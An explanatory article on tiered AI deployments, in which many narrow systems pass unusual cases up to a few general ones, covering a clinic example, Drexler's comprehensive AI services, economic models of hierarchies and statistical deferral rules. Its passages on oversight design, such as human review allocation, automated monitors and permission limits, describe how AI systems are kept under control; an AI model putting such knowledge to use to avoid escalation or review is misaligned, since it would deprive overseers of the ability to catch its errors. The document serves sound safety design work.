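# Tiered AI deployment: many narrow systems that escalate to a few general ones

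## What a tiered deployment is and what is claimed for it

A tiered deployment is an arrangement of AI systems in which many narrow systems handle routine cases and pass the rest to a few general ones. Each system in the narrow tier does one kind of task, with limited tools and permissions. Systems in the general tier are more capable, and people oversee them more heavily. Escalation means passing a case, or a question about it, from the narrow tier to the general tier or from an AI system to a person. Hospitals and banks have long organized human staff in this way. AI developers now copy the pattern, some because they think it is safer and some because small models cost less to run.

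### One case on its way up

Imagine a clinic that uses AI to answer messages from patients. One narrow system deals with repeat prescriptions. It can read a patient's medication list, renew a drug that is already on the list and send a reply, and for most messages that is enough. Then a patient asks for her usual blood-pressure tablets and adds that since last week she has felt faint whenever she stands up. The drug is on the list. A system that checked only the list would renew it, and that would be a missed escalation: an unusual case that the narrow tier handles itself when it should have passed it up. (A needless escalation is the opposite error, a routine case that goes up although the narrow tier could have handled it.)

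The deferral rule, by which a system decides whether to act or escalate, has to catch the remark about fainting. If it does, the narrow system stops without sending a renewal or a reply and prepares a handoff, which consists of the case and any information sent with it. The general system can then respond in three ways. It may send advice (for example, to ask whether she has started any new medicine and hold the renewal until she answers), after which the narrow system carries on. Anthropic's advisor tool, which lets a cheaper model consult a stronger one mid-task, works this way. The general system may instead send a decision (for example, no renewal and an appointment today), which the narrow system only carries out. Or it may take over the case and deal with the patient itself. If the general system cannot settle the matter either, the case goes to a doctor.

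Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Tiered Agentic Oversight*, built a working version for medical questions, with AI agents in the roles of nurse, physician and specialist. Each agent returns a risk level from low to critical, a confidence between 0 and 1, its reasoning in words, and a yes-or-no flag for escalation. One raised flag is enough to start an escalation, but the tier above can refuse it and send the case back with feedback. Refusals spare the upper tier some needless escalations, but they can also turn away cases that needed its attention. A system can escalate because it is sure of a danger, for example that fainting is a warning sign, and not only because it is in doubt. Kim and colleagues found that requests for human review often came with high confidence, and that most of those above 0.9 were for cases the system had rated as high or critical risk.

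*An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) uses a different trigger for escalation. Work starts at the lowest tier that can plausibly do it, and the tier above reviews the result. Work that fails review goes back with feedback for another try, and moves up only after a second failure. The narrow system therefore does not need to recognize its own limits, but the upper tier must review every result, which is the expense that escalation is meant to avoid.

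When a case is escalated, the reviewer needs the relevant evidence, the proposed action and the unresolved uncertainty, along with the authority to pause, reject or resume the work, according to the survey *LLM-based Agentic Reasoning Frameworks* (2025). Real handoffs can contain much less. In the staged set-up of *Governance at the Boundary* (2026), each AI agent writes a summary for the next, which sees only that summary and not the conversation with the customer or the results of any lookup. If the clinic's narrow system wrote "renewal request, patient reports some tiredness", a reviewer who saw only that summary would not know about the fainting, however skilled they were.

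A deployment can have more than two tiers. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes four for clinical work. Cheap classifiers sort the incoming material, mid-priced models screen it, the most capable models adjudicate what is ambiguous or risky, and people see only what remains. The third tier is needed because mid-priced models raise many false alarms, which would soon overwhelm human reviewers if sent to them directly.

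### Narrow in what respect?

"Narrow" and "general" each cover several properties. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) describes AI agents along four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. Three of these matter most in a tiered deployment, and they have plainer names. Range of skills is generality, from agents with one specialty to agents that shift between domains. Range of permissions is close to efficacy, which *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements* (2026) describes as an agent's ability to interact directly with its environment. In practice, this means which records a system can change, which messages it can send and how much money it can move. Freedom to act is autonomy, the capacity to act without external direction or control. Goal complexity, the ability to split a large aim into subgoals and pursue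 them over time, can count as one more skill here.

A system can be low on one of these lines and high on another. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's profiles include two examples. A Waymo robotaxi can only drive, but it does so without step-by-step instructions on streets where a mistake can kill someone. ChatGPT-3.5 in a plain chat window could write about nearly anything but couldn't change anything outside the window.

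The clinic's prescription system is an awkward case. Many developers today would build it from a large general model, a page of instructions and three permissions. It would then be narrow in its permissions and its freedom to act, but not in its skills. The nurse and specialist agents of Kim and colleagues are also of this type, because they are language models that get their roles from prompts. The distinction matters for safety because instructions restrain a model only as far as it follows them, whereas the system cannot use a permission it lacks, whatever the model knows and even if someone persuades it to try.

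### Designs that look similar

The obvious alternative to a tiered deployment is one general system that does everything. Kim and colleagues call reliance on a single general-purpose model fundamentally risky, because a missed drug interaction or an overlooked symptom can go unchecked. But with one system, no information can be lost in a handoff, and no weaker system has to recognize a case that is beyond its ability.

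An orchestrator is a capable system that splits a task and hands the parts down to workers. *Toward Agentic Optical Networks* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern in the management of fiber-optic networks, where developers break complex workflows into pieces and assign them to specialized agents. Like a tiered deployment, this arrangement has a few systems above many, but work starts at the top and moves down instead of starting at the bottom and moving up. This changes the risks. The orchestrator receives every task first, so its load grows with all the work and not only with the unusual cases, and a mistake in its plan reaches every worker. In a tiered deployment, some cases may never reach the most capable system.

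Routing by risk is the easiest to confuse with escalation. A classifier inspects each request on arrival and picks a model for it, as some current products do. If the subject is dangerous, the router may pick a weaker model, on the reasoning that it is less able to help someone do harm. Escalation would send a question about growing a pathogen in the laboratory to the best available judge because the question calls for judgment, while a risk router might send it to a less able model. Both policies are defensible, but a deployment that sends dangerous requests to weaker models cannot claim that its unusual cases reach the best judge.

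### Where the idea comes from

The safety argument goes back to Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler proposed "comprehensive AI services", a growing pool of task-focused systems, including some that build new ones. Together, these systems could do whatever a general agent could do. He was arguing against the picture, common at the time, of advanced AI as a single agent with its own goals.

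Two of the report's arguments bear directly on the narrow tier. The first is that off-task abilities use resources, so a developer who optimizes hard for one bounded task will remove them, much as a race car designer leaves out passenger seats. The second is that a component cannot use or pass on information that never reached it, even if nobody understands how the component works inside. The second argument has held up better. In the years that followed, cost pressure did not eliminate off-task abilities; companies found it convenient to serve one general model to everybody and narrow it by prompt.

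Drexler mentions escalation only in passing, in two places. In the first, Drexler pictures services as tiles covering a space of possible tasks. A task that falls through a gap goes to a "backstop" of broader, slower and costlier services, which then produces a new service to fill the gap. (In the clinic, by contrast, the general tier settles the case and leaves the narrow tier as it was.) The second passage is about when an AI system should ask a person, and it gives probably the best theoretical reason to think escalation can work. A system's model of what people would approve of will be imperfect, but its model of what would *concern* them should be more reliable, so it can ask for advice when it expects concern and is unsure of approval. Noticing that a case is troublesome may be easier than resolving it. If so, a modest system can decide which cases to pass to a better one. Drexler offers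 this as a plausible expectation, without measurements to support it.

Drexler acknowledges that the services model reduces the problem of controlling advanced AI but does not solve it, that no clear line separates safe services from unsafe agents, and that combined services might develop unintended agent-like behavior.

In 2023 Drexler returned to the theme with the "open agency" model, in which generative models propose plans, separate critics help select among them, and separate task agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, under budgets and schedules, while independent monitors guide revisions. Nothing escalates in this scheme, but it is a precursor of tiered deployment because it separates planning, judging and acting, so that AI systems which only *usually* do what people intend can still take part in consequential work. This division of labor does not imply a division of competence,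 since arbitrarily capable models could fill every role. Later enthusiasts tend to skip this point.

The cost argument comes from an NVIDIA position paper, *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025). It defines a small language model as one that runs on a common consumer device fast enough to serve one user, which in 2025 meant most models below 10 billion parameters. It argues that most of an AI agent's model calls are for repetitive, tightly scoped tasks, that small models can do these well enough, and that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. It concludes that small models should be the default, with large ones invoked "selectively and sparingly". For three open-source agents, the paper estimates that small models could take over 60% of calls (MetaGPT), 40% (Open Operator) and 70% (Cradle). It bases these estimates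 on a review of what each agent does, without having swapped in small models and measured the results.

Suppose a share *p* of calls moves from a large model to small ones, and a small-model call costs a fraction *c* of a large-model call. If all calls are of similar length, the new bill is (1 − *p*) + *pc* times the old one. When *c* is one tenth, moving 40%, 60% or 70% of calls reduces the bill to 64%, 46% or 37% of its original size. If small-model calls then became three times cheaper, the last figure would fall only to about 32%. Nearly all the remaining expense comes from calls to the large model, so the best way to save more is to send it fewer calls.

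The paper responds to three objections. The first is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation on any language task, and the paper replies that developers can fine-tune the small model for the task. The second is that a specialized model is harder to keep busy than a shared general one, which reduces the savings. The paper concedes that this is still unsettled. The third is that agents built on large models are an equally possible future and have a considerable head start. The paper grants the possibility but argues that the advantages of small models could plausibly overturn that lead. It doesn't address how a small model should recognize a call it can't handle. This matters little to the argument about cost, but the safety of a tiered deployment depends almost entirely on it. People who agree on the design can therefore still want different deferral rules, depending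 on whether they put more weight on escalating rarely to limit cost or on catching nearly every call the small model can't handle.

### Four claims about safety

The case for tiered deployment as a safety measure rests on four claims, some of which could hold for a given deployment even if others do not.

The simplest claim for tiered deployment is that fewer systems are capable of serious harm. Anthony Aguirre's essay Keep the Future Human argues that the least problematic AI systems are strong in one respect and weak in the others, such as an auction-bidding bot that is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. A clinic with a hundred systems of that kind and two powerful ones would need to worry most about the two. The claim is weaker if the hundred are general models in narrow roles. It also relies on counting systems individually, but a hundred copies of the same system share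 the same blind spot.

Another claim is that tiered deployment directs scarce oversight to where it matters. People cannot review every decision a large fleet makes, so *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) treats oversight as a problem of allocating attention, and escalation is a main way to allocate it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) offers some support, citing an experiment in which targeted escalation raised the rate of correct detections by about 15 percent over blanket oversight, with false alarms held to 1 percent of harmless cases. The explanation is that reviewers who must check everything give each case less attention. However, the work recommends an arrangement in which automated monitors inspect the full stream and people receive a selection from it. A tiered deployment that relies on each narrow system to report itself has no such monitor,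 so the result cannot be assumed to apply to it.

A third claim is that permissions stay limited. The prescription system cannot order a new drug, so no trick or malfunction will make it do so. Zabolotnii and colleagues add that permissions should be extended in stages. A system first only notices and alerts, then recommends under human review. However skilled it is, it may act directly, within set bounds, only after a record of safe and stable behavior. The permissions of the general systems are often overlooked. A general system that only advises needs hardly any, but one that takes over cases needs every permission those cases require, and if it serves many narrow systems, it accumulates the permissions for all of their cases.

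The last claim is that unusual cases reach the best judge. They do so only if a less capable one escalates them. When Kim and colleagues removed tiers one at a time, losing the lowest tier hurt safety most. They also found that putting the more advanced models in the lower tiers improved performance by over 2 percent compared with less favorable placements. These results come from one system on medical benchmarks, but they are some evidence against the usual design, which saves money by putting cheaper models in the lower tiers and better ones above.

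### What "safe" and "stable" mean

A tiered deployment is safe if, for each unusual case, the narrow tier detects it, the handoff conveys it intact, and whoever receives it handles it well. If each step succeeded 95 times in 100, independently of the others, about 86 unusual cases in 100 would pass all three. If the narrow tier detects only 70 in 100, at most 70 can pass all three, however good the general system is.

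A tiered deployment is stable if it keeps its tiered structure under heavy load, cost pressure and rising capability. Load depends on the span, which is the number of narrow systems that one general system can serve, and on utilization, the share of the general tier's capacity that is in use. Averages can hide correlated surges. When a manufacturer recalls a common drug, for example, every prescription system in the region escalates the same unusual event within the same hour. If the general tier does not answer, a narrow system designed to fail open renews the drug anyway, while one designed to fail closed stops and the patients wait.

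Cost pressure works more slowly, as somebody loosens the deferral rule a little each quarter. Rising capability could eliminate the tiers in two ways. As narrow systems improve, operators have reason to let them keep cases they used to escalate. *An Architecture for Long-Horizon Agents* makes a version of this a rule, in which the strong tier finds a recipe and the routine tier uses it to do the work from then on. And if general systems become cheap enough, the clinic may find no reason to keep a separate prescription system.

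## Economic models of who should handle which problems

Economists asked whether a separate narrow tier is worth keeping among human staff long before anyone asked it about AI. Their standard answer comes from a model of the firm that Luis Garicano published in 2000. Later models, including those that add AI to the firm, mostly change one or two of its assumptions.

### Common problems at the bottom, rare ones at the top

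*Knowledge-Based Hierarchies* (Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg, 2014) sets out the model and surveys the work that grew from it. A worker has one unit of time, meets one problem in that time, and produces something only if she can solve it. Some problems are common and others rare, but each costs the same to learn. A worker on her own would learn the most common problems first, stop when the next one is too rare to repay the cost of learning it, and leave that problem and all rarer ones unsolved.

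In Garicano's model, a worker who can't solve a problem can ask a colleague. Asking takes none of the worker's own time, but each question takes a fixed amount of the colleague's time, *h*, even if the colleague doesn't know the answer. This lets many people draw on the knowledge of a few who learn the rare problems. Garicano shows that in the best arrangement, one class of people produces and everyone else only answers questions. The producers know the common problems, the people they ask know rarer ones, and each layer is smaller than the one below it.

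The proof uses a swapping argument. Suppose the producers know how to solve some problems that are rarer than an equal number known to the layer above. If the two groups trade these problems, their learning costs stay the same and together they can still solve the same problems, but the producers get stuck less often and so ask fewer questions. Any arrangement that allows such a trade is therefore wasteful.

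In Garicano's firm, the layers' knowledge never overlaps, because an expert who never sees routine problems has no reason to pay to learn how to solve them. This result does not carry over to AI. A general model usually knows most of what a small one knows, and copying a trained model costs next to nothing, so removing the routine knowledge would save little. The lasting expense is running the larger model. The swap argument therefore still applies in a modified form, in which the expensive system should receive only the cases that the cheap one can't handle.

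The hierarchy also depends on people not knowing in advance who can solve a given problem. If they knew, they would take each problem straight to the right person instead of trying it themselves first. A clinic with a classifier that could route problems this accurately would have little use for escalation.

In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard used data on the earnings and organization of US lawyers to estimate that hierarchical work raises the industry's output by at least 30 percent. They got the figure by fitting a model of this family to the data, so it depends on the model being right. They also found that patterns of pay and of who works with whom generally fit the model's predictions.

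### How many workers one expert can serve

The formula for the span takes one line of reasoning. An expert has one unit of time. If she serves *n* workers, and each asks for help on a share *e* of cases, she receives *n* × *e* questions and spends *h* on each. Her time runs out when *n* × *e* × *h* = 1, so

span = 1/(*h* × *e*).

Here *h* is the time an expert spends per question divided by the time a worker spends per case. If *h* = 0.5 and workers escalate 2 percent of their cases, one expert can serve 100 workers. If they escalate 4 percent, she can serve 50. A narrow tier that settles 96 percent of cases therefore needs twice as many experts above it as one that settles 98 percent.

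Garicano assumes that *h* is below 1, since explaining a solution takes less time than carrying it out. That suits a general system that only sends advice. A general system that takes over the case has to do everything the narrow system would have done, and perhaps a good deal more because the case is unusual. The span shrinks accordingly:

| Share escalated | Span if *h* = 0.5 | Span if *h* = 1 | Span if *h* = 5 |
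|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 200 | 100 | 20 |
| 2% | 100 | 50 | 10 |
| 4% | 50 | 25 | 5 |
| 10% | 20 | 10 | 2 |

The size of each further layer likewise depends on the share of cases that the layers below it fail to solve. With 1,000 narrow systems, *h* = 0.5 and 2 percent of cases escalated, the general tier needs 10 systems. If those systems fail to solve 0.2 percent of all cases, and *h* is also 0.5 for a person, one person can handle the rest. These figures reflect the upper limit of what each expert can handle, because they assume that experts are always busy and that questions arrive at an even pace, whereas real questions arrive in bunches.

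### When generalists should outrank specialists

Garicano's experts know rarer things than the people below them. A general tier also covers more kinds of things, which is a separate reason for putting it on top. *On the Design of Hierarchies* (Hart and Moore, 2005) works out when breadth justifies that position.

Their hierarchy settles who gets their way. Each of a firm's assets has a chain of command, and the most senior person with an idea for using the asset carries it out. Take two assets, each with its own specialist, and a coordinator whose ideas need both assets at once. If the coordinator is senior, her ideas always go ahead. If she is junior, they go ahead only when neither specialist has one. Write *p* for the chance that a specialist has an idea, *s* for what that idea is worth and *g* for what the coordinator's is worth. Comparing the expected value of the two arrangements,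 Hart and Moore find that the coordinator should be senior when

(2 − *p*) × *g* > 2 × *s*.

Suppose there are two specialists, whose ideas are worth 10 each. A coordinator should always rank above them if her ideas are worth more than 20, and never if they are worth less than 10. If her ideas are worth 15, she should rank above them only if each specialist has an idea less than two-thirds of the time. Above that rate, both specialists have ideas at once so often that overruling them would too frequently sacrifice 20 to gain 15.

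That result assumes everyone's job is fixed. If the firm can also choose what each person thinks about, and people with broader remits have ideas less often, Hart and Moore find that broad remits always belong above narrow ones. A coordinator who seldom has ideas is worth having only if her ideas are very valuable, and an idea is worth nothing if a specialist controls one of the assets she needs. They compare this to tennis, where a player tries the fast, risky serve first and keeps the slow one in reserve. Ferreira and Sah (2012), in *Who gets to the top?*, reach a similar conclusion by assuming that people with different expertise find it hard to communicate. In their model, people higher up a multilayered hierarchy know about more areas, and the leader's knowledge is broader when the organization is more complex or faces more unpredictability.

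This supports giving the general tier the power to overrule, but it gives less support to escalation. Hart and Moore's coordinator can step in whenever she has an idea, whereas the general tier sees only what the narrow systems send it. Suppose the clinic's prescription system gets a routine request for blood-pressure tablets, and its appointment system gets a message from the same patient, who wants to move a check-up because she doesn't feel up to driving. Neither message looks odd enough to escalate, and only a system that saw both would make the kind of connection that the coordinator's job is to catch.

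Two of Hart and Moore's assumptions also fit AI badly. The first is that senior people without an idea defer to their juniors. A language model asked for its opinion nearly always gives one, so a general system with full authority might overrule a good specialist on every case it received. The second is that a blocked idea simply earns nothing. In their model, two people should never outrank each other on different assets, because each would block the other and neither would produce anything. But when an idea might be to send a patient the wrong drug, a designer could reasonably want two systems that can block each other.

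### What an added layer costs

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, derived a limit on the number of layers by assuming that each layer carries out only a fraction of what the layer above intends. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015), in *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, restate the argument. If the fraction is 0.9 at every step, two steps leave 81 percent of the original intention and three leave 73 percent. Each new layer multiplies the workforce by the span of control, but multiplies useful output by only 0.9 times the span. Information going up also degrades, because each layer retells what it heard. Williamson illustrated this with an experiment in which eighteen people each copied the previous person's drawing, starting with an owl and ending with a cat.

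With fewer layers, each manager has more subordinates and less time for each one. A hundred workers need two layers of managers if each manager handles ten people, and three if each handles five. If the fraction is 0.9 at every step in the flatter firm, the taller firm does better only if its closer supervision raises the fraction above about 0.93.

Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz disputed the limit in 1978, arguing that it depends on how supervision works and vanishes if employees can't tell when someone is checking them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that this argument needs some strong extra assumptions. Based on a simulation of how communication changes over time, they go further than Williamson and conjecture that every organization eventually reaches a point where the people in charge know too little even to diagnose what is wrong.

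That seems too pessimistic for AI systems, at least on the grounds given. The loss compounds because people retell things from memory, whereas software can pass on the patient's original message, unchanged, along with any summary. If each system sends only its own summary, the losses multiply as Williamson describes, which favors two tiers over four. The multiplication also applies to instructions, since a narrow system may misread an order that reaches it intact.

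### AI in the hierarchy

*The Turing Valley* (Ide and Talamàs, 2026) models a system in which machines attempt every problem first and people get the ones the machines fail to solve. Agents in the model can find out whether they can solve a problem only by trying it, so working in sequence saves people time. If a person and a machine tackled every problem together, the person would waste time on problems the machine could have solved alone. Each attempt takes one unit of time for people and machines alike, so the span is given by the formula above with *h* = 1.

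These models are mainly of interest for what they show about which problems reach the second solver. In one case, a machine tries each problem first, and the person who receives the rest can solve everything the machine can, and more. The machine then removes only problems that the person would have solved, so the remaining ones are harder than average. A small model below a large one from the same developer is in roughly this position. Suppose the large model can handle 95 percent of all cases and the small one 90 percent, all of which the large one can also handle. Of every 100 cases, 10 go to the large model, and it can solve 5 of them. It therefore gets wrong, or has to pass on, half of the cases it receives, even though it would score 95 percent on the full mix.

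Escalation works better when the person and the machine have different strengths. In one of Ide and Talamàs's numerical examples, both can solve 10 percent of problems, only the machine can solve another 30 percent, only the person can solve another 20 percent, and neither can solve the remaining 40 percent. A person working alone solves 30 percent of problems. A person who receives only the machine's failures solves 20 out of every 60, or a third, because the machine has removed 30 problems the person couldn't solve and only 10 the person could. This is an argument for building the two tiers differently, say from models trained on different data, rather than as large and small versions of one model.

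It also affects whether tiers survive as machines become more capable. Suppose the machine learns to solve a fifth of the problems that only the person could solve, and half of those that neither could. The share of all problems that only she can solve falls from 20 to 16 percent, but she now succeeds on 16 referrals out of 36, or 44 percent, because fewer problems she can't solve reach her. An hour of her time is therefore worth more, even though she is needed for fewer problems. Ide and Talamàs show that this can happen only when the person and the machine cannot fully combine their knowledge on a single problem. If she can finish whatever the machine has half-solved, then a machine that gets better at what she was good at always lowers the value of her time.

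Some models assume that a machine's failures are easy to recognize. *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy* (Xu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the observation that an AI system's wrong answers look just like its right ones to anyone who doesn't know the subject. In its model, a person checks everything that AI produces. The paper compares firms that use AI to replace or to assist people, at the bottom or at the expert layer, and the effects differ sharply. Replacing routine work at the bottom leads firms to hire fewer but more knowledgeable workers, because somebody has to catch the errors. Replacing the experts has the reverse effect.

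The reason is that AI reduces the expert time each question takes. Before AI, a worker who is stuck takes up an expert's time for a full consultation. Once AI gives the answers, the human expert only checks them and steps in when one is wrong. The knowledge the firm wants in its workers falls in proportion to the expert time per question. In one illustration, a consultation takes 0.8 of the time a case takes, and a check takes 0.3. If the AI is wrong one time in ten, a question takes 0.38 instead of 0.8, and the best worker to hire can solve 31 percent of problems instead of 65 percent. Workers then ask for help with 69 cases in 100, up from 35. The number of workers one human expert can support drops when the firm brings in the AI, from 3.6 to 2.1 if the AI can answer the easier half of all problems. It does not return to 3.6 until the AI can answer about 96 percent of them.

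Narrow AI systems earn no wages, but more knowledgeable ones cost more to build and run, so much the same trade-off should apply. When the general tier becomes cheaper, a good narrow tier is less worthwhile and more cases are escalated. This is a problem for stability, because the escalation rate rises just when the operator has concluded that the upper tier can cope. However, Xu and colleagues study AI in only one layer at a time. A tiered deployment has AI in both layers, where their two results imply opposite effects.

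### Whether general agents push out narrow ones

All of these models assume that the firm wants a hierarchy, but some writers on AI doubt that the narrow tier will last. Gwern Branwen's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) argues that systems that only advise will lose to systems that act. An agent does not have to wait for a human to approve each step, and it can become more capable by choosing which data to gather and which computations to run. Richard Ngo's *Comments on CAIS* (2019), a response to Drexler's proposal of comprehensive AI services, argues that many complex tasks do not divide neatly into parts. Ngo's example was writing the comments, which required keeping an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind most of the time.

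Branwen's objection is about freedom to act, which a narrow system can have plenty of, as a robotaxi does. It applies more to a deployment whose narrow systems must ask permission for everything than to one that lets them settle routine cases alone. Ide and Talamàs lend it some support in an earlier paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (2025), which finds that total output is higher if AI can work autonomously than if it can only assist. Ngo's objection is about range of skills, so it challenges the basic premise of a tiered design.

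Drexler replies to both in his report. Any technique that could produce a strong general agent could also produce better task-focused services, so developers would not need the agent to get the benefit. Large organizations already coordinate specialists to do things that no individual could, and broadly capable AI systems could coordinate narrower ones in the same way. For Drexler, the question is then what a single agent would add to these services. Ngo would presumably answer that it adds the overall impression, which no cost model includes.

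When a task can be divided between tiers, the choice depends on cost. If a general system costs 1 unit per case, a narrow system costs 0.1, and 2 percent of cases escalate at full price, the tiered deployment costs an average of 0.12 per case and saves 0.88. On running costs alone, it is cheaper as long as fewer than 90 percent of cases escalate. But suppose that in one of every 200 cases the narrow tier misses something the general system would have caught. The saving is gone if each miss does more damage than the cost of 176 general calls, or $8.80 at five cents a call.

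Falling AI prices weaken the case for tiers. If all AI becomes ten times cheaper, the break-even damage falls to 88 cents, because the saving shrinks while the harm from a missed case stays the same. Building a narrow system also has a fixed cost, which can be recovered only if the task is frequent. Similarly, Garicano's worker learns only the problems that come up often enough. Cost therefore favors narrow systems for common work where a mistake does little damage, or where the tier above is scarce, as doctors are. It favors the general agent for rare work and for work where a missed case does a lot of damage, which is where people most want the safety of tiers. The argument for tiers in those settings has to be that a general agent with every permission could itself do great damage. The calculation should include that risk, but nobody has a good figure for it.

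### Knowing that one has failed

In Garicano's model, a worker who meets a problem beyond her knows only that she doesn't know the solution, and the whole structure depends on her knowing this. Ide and Talamàs's machines find out whether they can solve a problem by trying, and Hart and Moore's agents always know whether they have an idea. No worker, machine or agent in these models ever solves a problem wrongly and moves on.

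The span formula is misleading without that assumption. If a narrow tier should escalate 4 percent of cases but misses half of those, it escalates only 2 percent. The formula then gives the tier above a span of 100 instead of 50, so the missed cases make the system look more efficient.

The safe alternative, which Xu and colleagues build in, is to check everything. If the general tier spends a time *v* checking each case that a narrow system handles, on top of answering questions, its span is 1/(*v* + *h* × *e*). With *h* = 0.5 and *e* = 2 percent again, and a check that takes a twentieth of the time of a case, the span falls from 100 to about 17. To keep the span at 100, a designer has to rely on the narrow systems to detect their own failures. In the clinic, a system that renews the fainting patient's tablets detects no failure and doesn't escalate, because it has treated the case as a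 common problem and solved that problem.

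## When to escalate, and how queues form

A narrow system can rarely be certain that it has failed, but it can estimate the chance that it is wrong. In 1970 the engineer C. K. Chow worked out when a machine with that estimate should answer and when it should decline. Chow was writing about pattern recognition, where engineers still call declining to answer the "reject option". In a tiered deployment, a narrow system that declines escalates the case to a general one.

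### Chow's rule

Let *W* be the cost of a wrong action, *L* the cost of asking, and *p* the system's chance of being right. On average, acting costs (1 − *p*) × *W* and asking costs *L*. The system should therefore escalate when (1 − *p*) × *W* is greater than *L*, which is the same as

*p* < 1 − *L*/*W*.

The confidence a system needs before it answers depends only on how bad escalating is relative to making an error. If escalating is a fifth as bad, the system should answer only when it is more than 80 percent sure. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that above that threshold, the decision is the same whether the system is 88 or 96 percent sure. If a wrong prescription does fifty times as much harm as escalating, the threshold rises to 98 percent. A system can therefore be right to escalate a case that it would very probably have handled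 well.

Raising the confidence threshold for escalation brings diminishing returns, as Chow also showed and *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) restates. At a threshold of 80 percent, the system would have got about one in five borderline cases wrong, so escalating five more of them prevents one error. At 98 percent, preventing one error takes fifty more escalations.

Chow's rule assumes that the value of *p* is known, that the expert is always right, and that the penalty for escalating is the same however busy the expert is. None of these assumptions is guaranteed to hold in a tiered deployment.

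### When the tier above can also be wrong

Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, derived the best rule for two models in sequence. The first should defer when the second model's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than the penalty set for deferring. If the narrow system has a 60 percent chance of being right and the general one 95 percent, escalating gains 35 points. If both have a 50 percent chance, escalating gains nothing, although a threshold on the narrow system's confidence would still escalate the case.

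Escalating a case whenever the first model's confidence falls below a threshold works as well as the best rule if the second model is equally reliable on every case. To test a situation where it isn't, Jitkrittum and colleagues paired a small image classifier, trained on every category in a standard photo collection, with a larger one trained on all the dog pictures but as few as 2 percent of the others. The confidence threshold escalated doubtful pictures of every kind, including many that the dog specialist was worse at classifying. A rule that also used the specialist's confidence did better, but it had to run the specialist on every picture, which escalation is meant to avoid. They then trained a small network to predict, from the first model's output alone, whether the second would do better. This also beat the plain threshold, though in one test the network fitted its training data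 too closely and did poorly on new pictures.

Another approach, learning to defer, takes the expert's strengths into account when training the narrow system. *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) explains the advantage with two groups of cases, the larger of which the expert classifies perfectly. A simple classifier trained alone on both groups fits neither. Trained together with its deferral rule, it leaves the larger group to the expert and learns to classify the smaller one well. This division is the most accurate, but it sends at least half of all cases to the expert, which no operator of a tiered deployment could afford. Some later methods limit the expert's workload, but most still learn the rule in advance from a fixed set of labeled cases, according to *Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (2026).

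### Confidently wrong on unfamiliar cases

All these rules need a good estimate of *p*, and the estimate is least reliable on unfamiliar cases. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues, 2021) separates two reasons to decline. A case may be ambiguous, because similar cases in the training data had different answers, or it may be novel, because the training data held nothing like it. A confidence score is good at catching ambiguity but can miss novelty. A classifier is like a line drawn between two clusters of points. A point near the line gets a low score, but a point far from both clusters can also be far from the line, and then it gets a high score even though the training data held nothing like it.

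The clinic's fainting patient could be such a point for a system trained only on ordinary renewals. As a remedy, Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate filter that compares each case with the training data before it reaches the main system. The filter doesn't account for which mistakes the main system tends to make, so it has to supplement a confidence threshold rather than replace it.

The learned deferral rules have not closed this gap. Jitkrittum and colleagues tested theirs on shifted data, but the shift consisted of categories with 50 training images each instead of 500, so the models had seen some examples of these rare cases. The researchers left cases unlike anything in the training data to future work.

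Small language models can be overconfident even on ordinary questions. In *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) audited the model of about 3 billion parameters that Apple lets developers use on its devices. On factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and was no higher for right answers than for wrong ones, so no threshold on that score could serve as a deferral rule. When asked 110 questions with a false premise, such as the properties of something that doesn't exist, the model confidently invented an answer to 69 percent. In the paper's test of another method, sampling several answers and declining to answer when they disagreed cut confident inventions from 75 to 3 percent.

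Agreement between samples is not always so informative, because a model can make the same mistake every time. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer each medical exam question 20 times. Even when all 20 answers agreed, one model was right only 79 percent of the time and the other 68 percent.

A designer can correct a threshold by measurement. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) adjusts a model's stated confidence using a held-out set of questions, then picks a threshold with a statistical guarantee on the error rate above it. This guarantee is useful for routine work, but it applies only to cases like those in the held-out set, and unusual cases are by definition unlike most of those.

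### A million cases a day

Suppose a narrow tier handles 1,000,000 cases a day, of which 1 percent, or 10,000, are unusual. It flags 80 percent of these, which is 8,000, and misses 2,000. It also flags 12,000 routine cases, so it escalates 20,000 cases a day. If the general tier gets 95 percent of the 8,000 unusual cases right, 7,600 are handled correctly. The other 2,400 unusual cases are not, and 2,000 of those never reached the general tier.

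If the operator could make only one improvement, perfecting the general tier would save another 400 cases, while raising the share of unusual cases that the narrow tier flags from 80 to 90 percent would save another 950. With the higher flagging rate, 9,000 cases would be escalated and 95 percent of them, or 8,550, would be saved, up from 7,600. One more percentage point of flagging saves 95 cases and one more point of general-tier accuracy saves 80, so the difference comes mostly from the narrow tier having more room to improve.

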